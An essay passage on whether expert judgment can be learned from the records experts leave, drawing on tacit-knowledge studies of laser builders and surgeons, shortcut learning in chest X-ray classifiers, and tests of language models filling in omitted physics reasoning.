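# Can expert judgment be learned from the products experts leave behind?

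## What a finished product records and what it leaves out

Experts leave records of their work, such as reports, papers, decisions, conversations, and logs of what they did at the controls. Beginners have always learned partly from these records, and machine learning systems now learn from them on a very large scale. The records show what an expert concluded or did far better than they show why. Researchers who study expertise have long asked whether a learner can recover the missing reasons, and the question now matters in practice to people who build AI systems.

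Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and writes one line: "Small left pneumothorax." A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The line records the conclusion and little else. The reader can't tell whether the radiologist noticed the faint edge of the lung or the dark, empty band beyond it, or whether the ward had phoned to warn that a needle had gone into the patient's chest an hour earlier. A fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, but the line doesn't show whether the radiologist considered that and ruled it out. The reader also doesn't learn how wide the gap had to be to count as a pneumothorax.

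The line is a *product*, meaning anything an expert's work leaves on record: a text, a decision, a conversation or a log of actions. *Judgment* is what leads the expert from a situation to a choice. It has four parts:

- *cues used*: the features of the situation that moved the expert, such as the edge of the lung;
- *private information*: facts the expert acted on that are absent from the record the learner sees, such as the call from the ward;
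- *intermediate reasoning*: the steps between situation and choice, including rejected options such as the skin fold;
- *standards of evaluation*: how the expert would rate other answers, for instance whether a missed pneumothorax is worse than a false alarm.

### Why parts of judgment go missing

Experts sometimes have knowledge that shows in what they do but that they have not put, or cannot put, into words. This is called tacit knowledge. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 breast-imaging specialists 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to score each one from 0 (confident normal) to 100 (confident abnormal). Forty of the images came from women who later developed cancer but whose mammograms showed no visible sign of it. The study measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that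 a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median reader reached about 0.81 on visible cancers and 0.555 on cancers with no visible sign. The second effect is small, but 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5. The original screening reports on these women had been "normal", so whatever the specialists sensed was revealed only because they were asked for a score.

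Such a skill can seem more wordless than it is. Earlier glimpse experiments had found that radiologists could tell that something was wrong but could not point to it. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) reports a similar test in which many of the clicks scored as misses still gave rough information about where the mass was. Some of the apparent inability may therefore come from strict scoring. Doctors also become less conscious of how they reason as diagnosis becomes automatic with experience, according to *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records*.

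In other cases the expert could state something but sees no need to. People captioning a photo, for example, write "a cat and a dog" and seldom "a cat left of a dog", because the position rarely matters to readers. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images, contain usable language about spatial position. They also had annotators caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With a standard instruction, 2 captions in 100 mentioned something absent from the picture. When the instruction asked for such statements, 52 did. Asking for longer captions did not have this effect; people wrote more of what they already tended to write.

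The format can also exclude judgment. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the biologist Peter Medawar argued that the scientific paper is a fraud in the sense that it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, not that its results are false. He objected that the conventional layout shows the scientist gathering facts without expectations and interpreting them only at the end, when in fact an expectation guided every choice of what to observe. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, add that papers omit failed experiments and rejected hypotheses to tell a linear story. They also checked 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine learning papers and found only 45.4% fully specified in the papers. Much of what is missing is technical detail, such as settings, and would not count as judgment. The discarded failures are closer to it, since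 each one records an option that somebody tried and gave up.

Hospital notes show how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. Brown, Parsons Leigh and colleagues (2018), in *Transfers from intensive care unit to hospital ward*, read the records of 32 patients closely and found that doctors routinely wrote down plans but rarely the rationale, even when they had started or stopped a drug. Senior doctors' notes often contained phrases such as "I think", while trainees' notes, which tended to follow a standard template, mostly did not. Perhaps the template discourages trainees from recording their reasoning, or perhaps they keep their opinions to themselves. Notes also omit some of what was said. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compares notes with recordings of 49 clinic visits, and most of the notes left out part of what had happened.

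How to recover what a product leaves out depends on why it was left out. An expert who saw no need to mention a cue will usually mention it when asked, and a lab can keep a log of its failures alongside its papers. Neither remedy helps much when a radiologist has seen an image for half a second and has only a feeling that something is wrong.

### How a model learns from products

A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, as *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) notes. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the token the author wrote, and repeats this over an enormous body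 of text. Developers usually then train the model further on example answers and feedback.

The same procedure works for actions. A *policy* is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. *Behavioral cloning* trains a policy to predict the expert's recorded action from the recorded situation. It starts from N pairs, each with a situation s and the action a that the expert took there. The policy π gives every possible action a probability, and training searches for the policy with the smallest average loss:

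loss = −(1/N) × Σ log π(a | s)

Suppose the expert reported a pneumothorax. The loss for that case is about 0.1 if the policy gave this action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. Once the loss on cases held back from training stops falling, the fitted policy is ready to use on new cases. Next-word prediction is behavioral cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

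An X-ray classifier also fits this pattern. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) used two public collections of chest X-rays, one with 224,314 images and one with 112,120. In both, software had extracted the diagnostic labels from radiologists' written reports, so a network trained to predict these labels from the images learns to reproduce the radiologists' one-line conclusions.

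The formula includes the expert's action and the probability the policy gave it, but not how the policy arrived at that probability. Two policies that rely on different cues but produce the same probabilities get the same loss, so the loss provides no basis for selecting the one that works as the expert does.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from a score instead of copying an expert's actions. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. This requires a reward that reflects what people want.

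### Three standards of success

Saying that a model learned an expert's judgment can mean that it matches the expert on cases similar to those in the records, that it still performs well when conditions change, or that it has recovered the expert's actual reasons. People often show the first and then write as though the other two followed.

Collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, shows why this does not follow. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the smaller of those two X-ray collections. It reached an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax on test images from the same collection, in line with published results. A radiologist on the team reviewed the errors and noticed that the missed cases tended to lack a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.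 The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure looked good because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, which meant those patients were already being treated. The model performed poorly on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

Doctors insert a chest drain after pneumothorax has been diagnosed, so the drain cannot be how a radiologist first recognizes the disease. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides evidence beyond the error pattern that the network did use it. Model confidence in pneumothorax was consistently higher for images with a drain, whether or not the patient had the disease.

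Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested an extreme version of this effect by choosing training images so that 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. On test images where diseased lungs had drains and healthy lungs did not, a standard network scored an AUC of 0.995. On images with the reverse pattern, it scored 0.226, far worse than guessing. Given an untreated collapsed lung and a healthy lung with a drain, it rated the healthy lung as more likely to be collapsed about three times in four. Rescaling the network's scores separately for images with and without a drain brought the AUC to 0.73 on both test sets. The network had therefore learned real signs of disease, but the drain had outweighed them. The correction required knowing which images contained a drain, which the original labels did not record.

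A model that is right for the wrong reasons can be harder to catch than one that fails when conditions change, because its accurate predictions may hide the problem. Physics is a good place to test for this because the right rule is known. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the positions of orbiting planets. The transformer accurately predicted orbits it had not seen, but when it was trained further to output the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), traces this partly to how much history the network receives. The network learns a Keplerian model, which works from the shape of the orbit, when it receives a long run of past positions, and a Newtonian model, which works from forces, when it receives only the last two. The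 orbits supported both models, and a design choice about the network determined which one it learned.

How much the expert's reasons matter depends on the use. A hospital may need only a model that keeps reading scans accurately when the scanner, the patients or the treatment practices change. Someone who wants to teach novices, or to predict where the model will fail, also needs the reasons.

### The argument from absence

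There is a short argument that a model trained on products cannot learn some parts of expert judgment, because it learns only from what the products contain and the products leave those parts out.

A commentary from the think tank Brookings, *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)*, argues that somebody must put an expert's tacit knowledge into words before AI can learn it. Collins and Thorne (2026) make the case more carefully in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, using a study of how gravitational-wave physicists decided to ignore a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on tacit knowledge built up in conversations within a closed group of experts, which language models cannot, or at present do not, access. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces the worry to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1972 that AI built from symbols and rules would fail because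 rules cannot capture skilled know-how. He was objecting to writing the rules by hand, so his argument does not automatically apply to systems that learn from examples.

Data may contain knowledge that nobody has put into words. An essay in Communications of the ACM gives the example of face recognition, which computers learned from labeled pictures even though nobody can explain how they recognize a face. The Brookings requirement that knowledge first be put into words is therefore too strong, at least for perception. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) goes further, proposing that language models can infer an expert's unstated decision process from examples of the expert's behavior.

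The caption study is harder to interpret. In one family of openly documented models, more data and bigger networks barely helped with negation and did not help with spatial position or before and after. Yet OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scored above 97% on position and 97% on before and after, though only 65% on negation. Its training data are secret, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it inferred what captions omit or whether somebody paid annotators to write it down.

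A hypothetical doctor admits every patient with chest pain who is over sixty, sends the others home, and never writes down the rule. A few hundred records of ages and decisions would be enough to infer it. If the doctor instead goes by how frightened the patient looks, and the records don't describe faces, the decisions will seem partly random however many records there are. If the doctor goes by age, but every patient over sixty in the records came by ambulance and no younger patient did, age and arrival by ambulance will explain the decisions equally well. The physicists who ignored the fringe paper also left a kind of trace, since a paper that experts ignore goes uncited. Whether a model could infer their reasons from the missing citations would have to be tested.

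## Laser builders who could not work from published papers

By the time Harry Collins and Thorne wrote their 2026 paper on gravitational-wave physicists, Collins had spent more than fifty years studying how scientists pass on unwritten knowledge. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he was a sociology student looking for a thesis topic in 1970 when he came across a group at his university trying to copy a new kind of laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) widened the study to all the British laboratories he could find that were building one. The builders could work from published papers, and nobody could dispute whether they had succeeded, because the laser either worked or it didn't.

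### Seven laboratories and one laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a carbon dioxide laser. Engineers wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but the electric current that should excite the gas evenly tends to collapse into an arc at high pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. Origin had a working laser in early 1968 and announced it two years later, once it was declassified. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

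In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two belonged to the government and five to universities. He found them by asking each laboratory for the names of others, a method that could easily miss a group working alone from the journals. So he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original work. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four, and the citation search one, all of them already on his list.

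Most British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in New Scientist. A more detailed journal article followed in June 1970, and about thirteen papers a quarter then cited it. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. One reason is that scientists wrote the early articles to claim priority, not to instruct. A member of Origin told Collins that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for somebody else to do it.

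The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. Often a group would visit, go home, fail, and then telephone or visit again. Scientists also told Collins of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

### What the visits supplied

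The other laboratory could have published some of what visitors learned. The universities saw each other as competitors, and their scientists often answered a visitor's questions without volunteering anything more, so a visitor who did not know what to ask could learn very little.

In other cases nobody was hiding anything. One version of the laser used electrodes with a curve called a Rogowski profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that builders had to machine it very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The equations gave the ideal shape but not the tolerance, which is a standard of evaluation.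 Without it, a careful reader aimed for far more precision than the laser needed.

The source laboratories did not fully understand their own machines either. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. A spokesman for Origin recalled that only his earlier experience let him see why another laboratory's laser worked. Its success depended on the transformer's inductance (how strongly it opposes a change in current), which people at the time thought insignificant.

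Collins wrote a second paper on the laser with R. G. Harrison in 1975 and has returned to the subject many times since. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of his work, quotes a simpler example from one of these later accounts. The wire to the top of the laser, the "top lead", had to be short because its inductance also mattered. Early builders did not necessarily know this, but they copied existing designs and so used short leads "without knowing why".

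A working laser therefore contained information that the articles lacked. Copying it resembles behavioral cloning, since the builder reproduces what the expert did, including features whose purpose neither of them knows. It also has the same weakness, because the copy must include every feature that matters and the builder cannot tell which those are. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work, and the group gave up after failing to explain why.

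According to the critique, the short lead cannot be an example of tacit knowledge, because nobody seems to have known about it. This is a fair point about the word "knowledge", and it also shows a limit of interviews. Experts omit a good deal when they speak, too, but an interviewer can sometimes draw out what they know and have left unsaid. No interview could have drawn out the importance of the top lead from people who were unaware of it.

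### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His starting point was that "we can know more than we can tell", as when we recognize a familiar face. According to the essay in Communications of the ACM, people often use this sentence to sum up the main obstacle for early AI, especially in perception. The sentence could mean that people cannot put all their knowledge into words at one time, or that some of it can never be put into words.

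In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins tried to remove the ambiguity by distinguishing three kinds of obstacle that prevent people from writing a piece of knowledge down.

*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid for social or practical reasons. Somebody keeps it secret or does not realize that the reader needs it. In a review of the book for the Polanyi Society's journal, the physician Stephen Henry gives the example of a doctor who is running late and does not notice that a patient is annoyed. The patient could have said so, or the doctor could have paid more attention.

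More text could in principle supply this kind of knowledge, though it can take a lot. By 1974 one journal had printed an unusually full set of instructions for a TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build a laser from them. It first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. When Collins wrote, nobody yet knew whether the laser would work.

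*Somatic* tacit knowledge is skill that depends on the human body. Polanyi pointed out that a cyclist who starts to tip over at an angle α, while moving at speed v, has to steer into a curve whose radius r follows this rule:

r ∝ v² / α

To balance at twice the speed, a cyclist must steer a curve with four times the radius. No person can ride a bicycle by calculating this, although a robot with much faster reactions might. So a text can describe a bodily skill correctly, but a human reader still has to practise to learn it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* criticizes Collins for using facts about robots to decide how tacit a cyclist's knowledge is, since those facts don't change what the cyclist knows. This seems right about human knowledge, but Collins's question is more useful for training a machine, which may not have the limits that make the description useless to a person.

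*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. According to another review of the book (Taber, 2013), Collins locates it in society as a whole and describes individuals as parasites that feed on it. Language is the standard example. Collins had made the same basic argument in 1974, using the letter x in algebra. People who know algebra understand that x means the same in chalk as in print, that a capital X may mean something else, and that x can stand for different amounts in two equations while they use it "in the same way" in both. Anyone who tries to write down all such rules ends up with something like a list of every past use of x, and Collins held that such a list gives no guidance on how to use x in future. More text would not help, because a person has to pick up the practice by joining the community.

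Language models are a problem for this argument. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, held that people can pass on abilities such as forming acceptable sentences only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models acquired that ability from an enormous collection of past uses in text, which is close to the list that Collins thought could not guide anyone. His 2026 paper with Thorne instead emphasizes the private conversations of experts. If the obstacle is only that nobody has given the models a record of these conversations, then the missing knowledge is relational after all.

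Other critics doubt that collective tacit knowledge exists. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact with each other, not that a group holds knowledge over and above what its members know.

### Collins's answers to two objections

One objection is that "tacit" may only mean "not yet written down". Collins's 2001 definition is open to this objection because it covers both knowledge that people "cannot" put into words and knowledge that they "have not". Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, finds the border between tacit and explicit unclear for the second, relational kind, which includes secrets. Zwart (2013), in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, recommends always stating for whom and when knowledge is tacit. The role of the transformer's inductance, for instance, was tacit for almost everybody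 in 1970 but explicit for anyone who later read Collins.

Collins concedes that scientists often come to recognize and explain things they once did without noticing, and he leaves open whether they will eventually explain everything. But he gives two reasons why this matters little for now. First, anything a person puts into words still relies on abilities, such as understanding language, that nobody can fully explain. Second, as long as science advances, there will be new experiments at the stage the TEA laser was at in 1970, when even the people who could build one did not know what they were doing right, and an explanation written later does not help someone who has to learn the technique now.

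The other objection is that a few laboratories cannot show that text is insufficient. *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* (Pinch, 2013) questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them. In 1974 Collins himself called the laser untypical and "probably untypically suitable" for his argument, because the field was new and much of the knowledge was embodied in visible equipment. He also accepted that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything, and a British and a French laboratory had come within about six months of Origin in building the more advanced version. Authors were also deliberately holding details back, so the failures show only that these articles were inadequate, not that no article could have been adequate.

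The sapphire study partly answers this. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported sapphire crystals with a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Q measures how long an object rings after something strikes it. For about twenty years, no Western laboratory measured a Q above about 50 million. A group at Glasgow visited Moscow for a week in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high value. After he returned for another week in the summer of 1999, the group measured more than 100 million.

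Much of what the Glasgow group learned from the visitor was how to hang the crystal in a loop of thread without losing energy. The Russians' book mentioned that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but it did not explain how much to use. Experimenters judged this by the band of grease the thread left behind. The visitor sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. He also used a very short thread, which the book showed in a diagram that a reader could easily take as schematic. Above all, he was patient. After several runs gave the same result, the Glasgow physicists would have accepted the value, but he would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

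So the Russians had printed some of the decisive facts, but their readers could not tell how much weight to give them. Collins calls this "mismatched salience". An experiment has an indefinite number of details that might matter, and the expert and the learner pay attention to different ones. As a partial remedy, he suggests that papers report how difficult the work was, including how many months and failed runs it took. Readers would then at least know how long to persist.

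Taber's review classes craft knowledge that spreads only through personal contact as collective. Collins's own analysis of the sapphire case does not support this. He found that no collective, language-like knowledge seemed to have passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared a broad scientific language. The exchange mostly involved noticing, showing and judging amounts. Words convey some of this clumsily, but a video of the visitor at work might have conveyed much of it.

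### Filling in the unwritten steps of theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists also leave things out of their papers, but they mostly omit reasoning. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grading the Unspoken*, tested whether language models could supply it. They wrote twelve questions about quantum field theory, which describes particles and forces, and string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. Each question contains a statement that experts often repeat without the full argument, and the model must explain why it is true. The researchers graded the answers of nine models, one of them in two modes, at five levels.

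| Level | What the answer must do | Gemini 3.1 Pro (best) | Median of ten | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | State the correct conclusion | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 1 | Identify the key concepts | 12 | 10.5 | 6 |
| 2 | Connect them in a chain of reasoning | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Supply the steps that experts usually omit | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Add something further, such as the limits of the claim | 6 | 0 | 0 |

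*Number of questions out of twelve on which the answer met each level.*

One question is why symmetry breaking can happen only in an infinitely large space. Symmetry breaking means a system settles into one of several equally good states, as a magnet settles on a direction. A level 1 answer has to mention ideas such as quantum tunneling, which lets a system slip from one state to another. A level 2 answer has to explain that in a finite space tunneling mixes the states, so the system never settles into one. A level 3 answer has to include the step the argument depends on, that tunneling becomes exponentially weaker as the volume grows and disappears when the volume is infinite.

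Most models could therefore give the right conclusion and a plausible outline but not the missing step. GPT-5.2 supplied that step on seven of the twelve questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on eleven. With so few questions, small differences between models mean little, but a gap between three and eleven is hard to attribute to chance.

Several models did worst on two questions that Yu and colleagues call "conceptual hinges", where the solver has to see the problem differently before starting. Qwen3.5 averaged 3.75 points out of 5 on questions that needed only a straightforward derivation and 0.5 on these two. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 on both types, so not all language models have this difficulty.

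One of the hinge questions concerns an apparent contradiction. Physicists often say that a symmetry with an "anomaly" fails in quantum physics, yet they also rely on such symmetries in quantum calculations. Both statements can be true because the word has two meanings. One kind of anomaly destroys the symmetry, and the other leaves it intact but prevents physicists from building a force on it. The researchers asked the question again with a hint to check whether "anomaly" had the same meaning in both statements. Seven of the ten scores rose, two stayed the same and one fell. Qwen3.5's score rose from 0 to 4.

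Yu and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but failed to choose the right framing of the problem. They say the hint adds no technical content, which is true, but it gives away most of the solution. The models had the relevant facts and needed to be told which distinction mattered. The man from Origin could give a laser builder roughly the same help by pointing at the transformer.

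The missing steps in this test are all relational in Collins's sense. Experts omit them because other experts do not need them, but they can be written down, and Yu and colleagues included every one in the grading criteria. Gemini's result shows that a system trained largely on text can supply nearly all of these steps, even though papers and textbooks usually omit them. It does not show whether Gemini inferred the steps or whether they were in its training data, perhaps in lecture notes. Other researchers have trained models specifically to infer the reasoning missing from a text.

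Theoretical physics gives such a system an advantage that the laser builders lacked. A missing step in a derivation has to fit the steps before and after it, so a reader who proposes one can check whether it does. Readers of the articles on the TEA laser could not check the length of the top lead in this way. A reader who knew electronics well might have suspected that the length mattered, but would have had to build the laser to find out.

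## Surgeons who leave out decisions when they teach

A trainee surgeon seems better placed to learn than someone building a laser from a journal article, because the expert is in the room and is trying to explain. To test how much such experts explain, researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three surgeons in 2010 teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which the surgeon cuts through the front of the neck to open an airway. They then compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps, made up of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

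According to *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), the surgeons left out an average of 71% of the knowledge items, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions when teaching. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. Each surgeon then gave an interview about the same operation. Without prompts, they described an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%). With structured prompts, they described 31 (66%) but still left out about 15.

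These percentages come from very few people. Three surgeons each had five decisions to mention, and together they left out 11 of the 15. One more mention would have lowered the 73% to 67%.

The researchers built the list by interviewing three more surgeons with the same technique, so an "omitted" step is one that other surgeons mentioned under questioning. Some omissions may be real differences in how surgeons operate. And if every surgeon overlooked a step, as the early laser builders overlooked the length of the top lead, the list would not contain it and the true rate of omission would be higher.

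Some of the same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern in colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons whom their department regarded as outstanding teachers, and told them to think aloud and be thorough. The surgeons each described between 25% and 43% of the decisions.

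Some items on these checklists hardly matter to a lesson. The first action listed is obtaining the patient's consent, which a surgeon in the middle of the procedure has little reason to mention. Other items matter a great deal, such as deciding how hard one can push without causing harm. But a trainee who reads that item learns only that there is a limit and still has to learn where it is, just as readers of the Russians' book knew that the thread needed grease but not how much.

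### Where the 70% figure comes from

Writers on surgical training often repeat that experts omit 70% of what a novice needs. In *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017) put the figure at almost 70% of the information, citing *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* by Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012). That paper's abstract contains two figures of about 70%, but neither supports the claim in this form.

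Clark and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged stretch of the main artery in the thigh. Four surgeons described it from memory, and five did so with instruments and visual aids in front of them. The tenth, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The four who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps, which are only part of the information a novice needs.

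The abstract also describes the interview as about 70% more complete and accurate than the other methods, which is a different quantity. If one description contains 70% more than another, the shorter one contains 1/1.7, or about 59%, of what the longer one does, so it leaves out about 41%.

The narrower claim, that surgeons leave out around 70% of the decisions, fits the 2014 result and the colonoscopy study, where the three surgeons left out between 57% and 75%. However, Clark and Sullivan worked on all three studies, which share a method and its weaknesses. In the shunt study, only one surgeon had the interview, and that surgeon may have been good at explaining. The 2014 study is stronger on this point because it compared the same surgeons before and after prompting.

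### Why practised steps are hard to report

The usual explanation is that practice makes steps automatic. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) explains how this would work by proposing that people can report what passes through short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at once. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to hold intermediate results there, such as 315, and can report them. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer directly from long-term memory, so there are no intermediate results to report.

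With practice, more of a task becomes automatic, like adding 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, or translating it in advance into instructions the machine can run directly. The compiled program typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results are no longer available.

Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have "literally lost access" to the decisions they make while operating. Yet their checklist came from interviewing those experts. In the 2014 study, too, prompting added 11 steps to the 20 that surgeons had recalled unaided. The studies don't show whether the surgeons could have reported many of the missing steps all along, which would make this knowledge relational in Collins's sense, or worked them out during the interview.

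### What happens in the interview

Cognitive task analysis uses structured interviews to uncover the decisions and cues that an expert leaves out of an ordinary description. Morozova and colleagues used a three-stage version to interview four liver transplant surgeons at a hospital in Edinburgh.

In the first stage, called a *task diagram*, the interviewer asks the surgeon to break the operation into three to six steps and say which require difficult thinking. The combined diagram had five steps: opening and assessing the patient, removing the old liver, assessing the donated one, implanting it, and closing. All four surgeons said that removing the old liver and implanting the new one were hard.

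The interviewer then conducts a *knowledge audit*, asking eight standard questions about aspects of expertise. For each answer, the interviewer also asks for an example, the cues and strategies involved, and why a novice would find it difficult. One question is about the "big picture", meaning what the surgeon has to keep track of throughout. One surgeon listed the difficulty of the operation, the time, the patient and the quality of the organ, and added that novices tend to concentrate on whichever part they are learning.

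In the third stage, a *simulation interview*, the expert works through an invented case. Morozova and colleagues left it out because it would have added an hour and a half of interviewing and the surgeons had little time.

The interviewers then combined the answers into a table of eleven difficult judgments. One is how to remove the old liver in reasonable time, which depends partly on who is collecting the donated organ. A surgeon who trusts that colleague and is confident in the organ can start before it arrives. A log of the operation would record the early start but not the trust behind it. Even a trainee who has read the rule can't apply it without knowing the colleague.

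The surgeons sometimes struggled to recall specific cases, because operations in which their expertise had prevented a complication were not memorable. An interviewer can prompt their memory with a recording, as in the colonoscopy study, where the interviewer went through each surgeon's own video and asked about the decisions in it. This is slow work; Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of one procedure took about 30 hours.

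### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

An expert who answers every question may still be wrong about the reasons for their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They reviewed evidence that people sometimes don't notice something that influenced them, or notice it but don't realize it had any influence. In these experiments, people were no more accurate than outside observers in explaining what caused their own behavior.

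Ericsson and Simon replied that people in such experiments had to guess because they were asked for information they had never paid attention to. They distinguished this from *thinking aloud*, in which people say whatever is already passing through their minds during a task. Thinking aloud may slow people down a little but should not change how they do the task. *Explaining* can change it, because people have to attend to reasons and connections they would otherwise have ignored.

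Reports made after a task vary in quality. A person asked about one specific episode right after it can still draw on memory, but a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites them to theorize about what they did. Leading questions are also risky. If a person mentions an intermediate goal unprompted, that is better evidence than a "yes" when an experimenter asks whether they had it.

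The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both would expect experts to answer poorly when asked about influences they never noticed. It remains uncertain how much of expert judgment comes from such influences.

The surgeons in the colonoscopy lessons had to describe steps and decisions to a resident, which is explaining rather than pure thinking aloud by Ericsson and Simon's standard. Going back over the video has the advantage of directing the surgeon's memory to a particular event, but the interviewer's questions may suggest the answers. The knowledge audit goes further, since its question about why novices find something hard openly calls for a theory.

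A finished interview therefore probably contains both memories and guesses, and a reader can't reliably tell them apart. One check is to compare what experts say with what they do. Researchers have done this by comparing tutors' stated rules with rules that a model inferred. But a guess may be good enough for teaching. If a surgeon works out during an interview that swelling in a certain place calls for a different approach, a trainee can use that rule even if the surgeon wasn't following it before.

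### Training built on the interviews

The evidence that such interviews help trainees is fairly good. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants. In four pooled trials, people whose training drew on the interviews scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge of the procedure than people with conventional training. In four trials that rated surgical trainees' technical performance, the difference was 2.06 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people, and by convention a difference above 0.8 counts as large.

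Medical students did not clearly benefit. Two trials that tested only students, one on cricothyrotomy and one on gallbladder removal, found no significant difference in technical performance. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use the decisions that experts describe. This is plausible, but the report of the cricothyrotomy trial did not explain how the experts' knowledge was obtained, so the course itself may have been weaker. In another cricothyrotomy trial, the interview-based and traditional courses produced equal results on the knowledge measure.

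It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the interviews. In one trial, the interview-based group used a multimedia website while the other group read a technical manual. Another trial found that a study day and a multimedia tool worked equally well when both drew on expert interviews, which suggests the medium may not matter much. A cleaner test would give two groups the same course, but leave the decisions identified in the interviews out of one group's version.

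Only one study, in which trainees inserted a tube into a large vein, reported patient outcomes. The group given interview-based teaching had no complications and the other group had two, too few to draw a conclusion.

### Recording an expert's reasoning to train a model

Developers of language models can train them on elicited reasoning, since a transcript is already text. Collecting it from ordinary people is cheap. For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), researchers collected 1,346 usable think-aloud transcripts from 236 people recruited online. But they deliberately wrote problems that needed no special expertise, and about 62% of the transcripts ended in a wrong answer.

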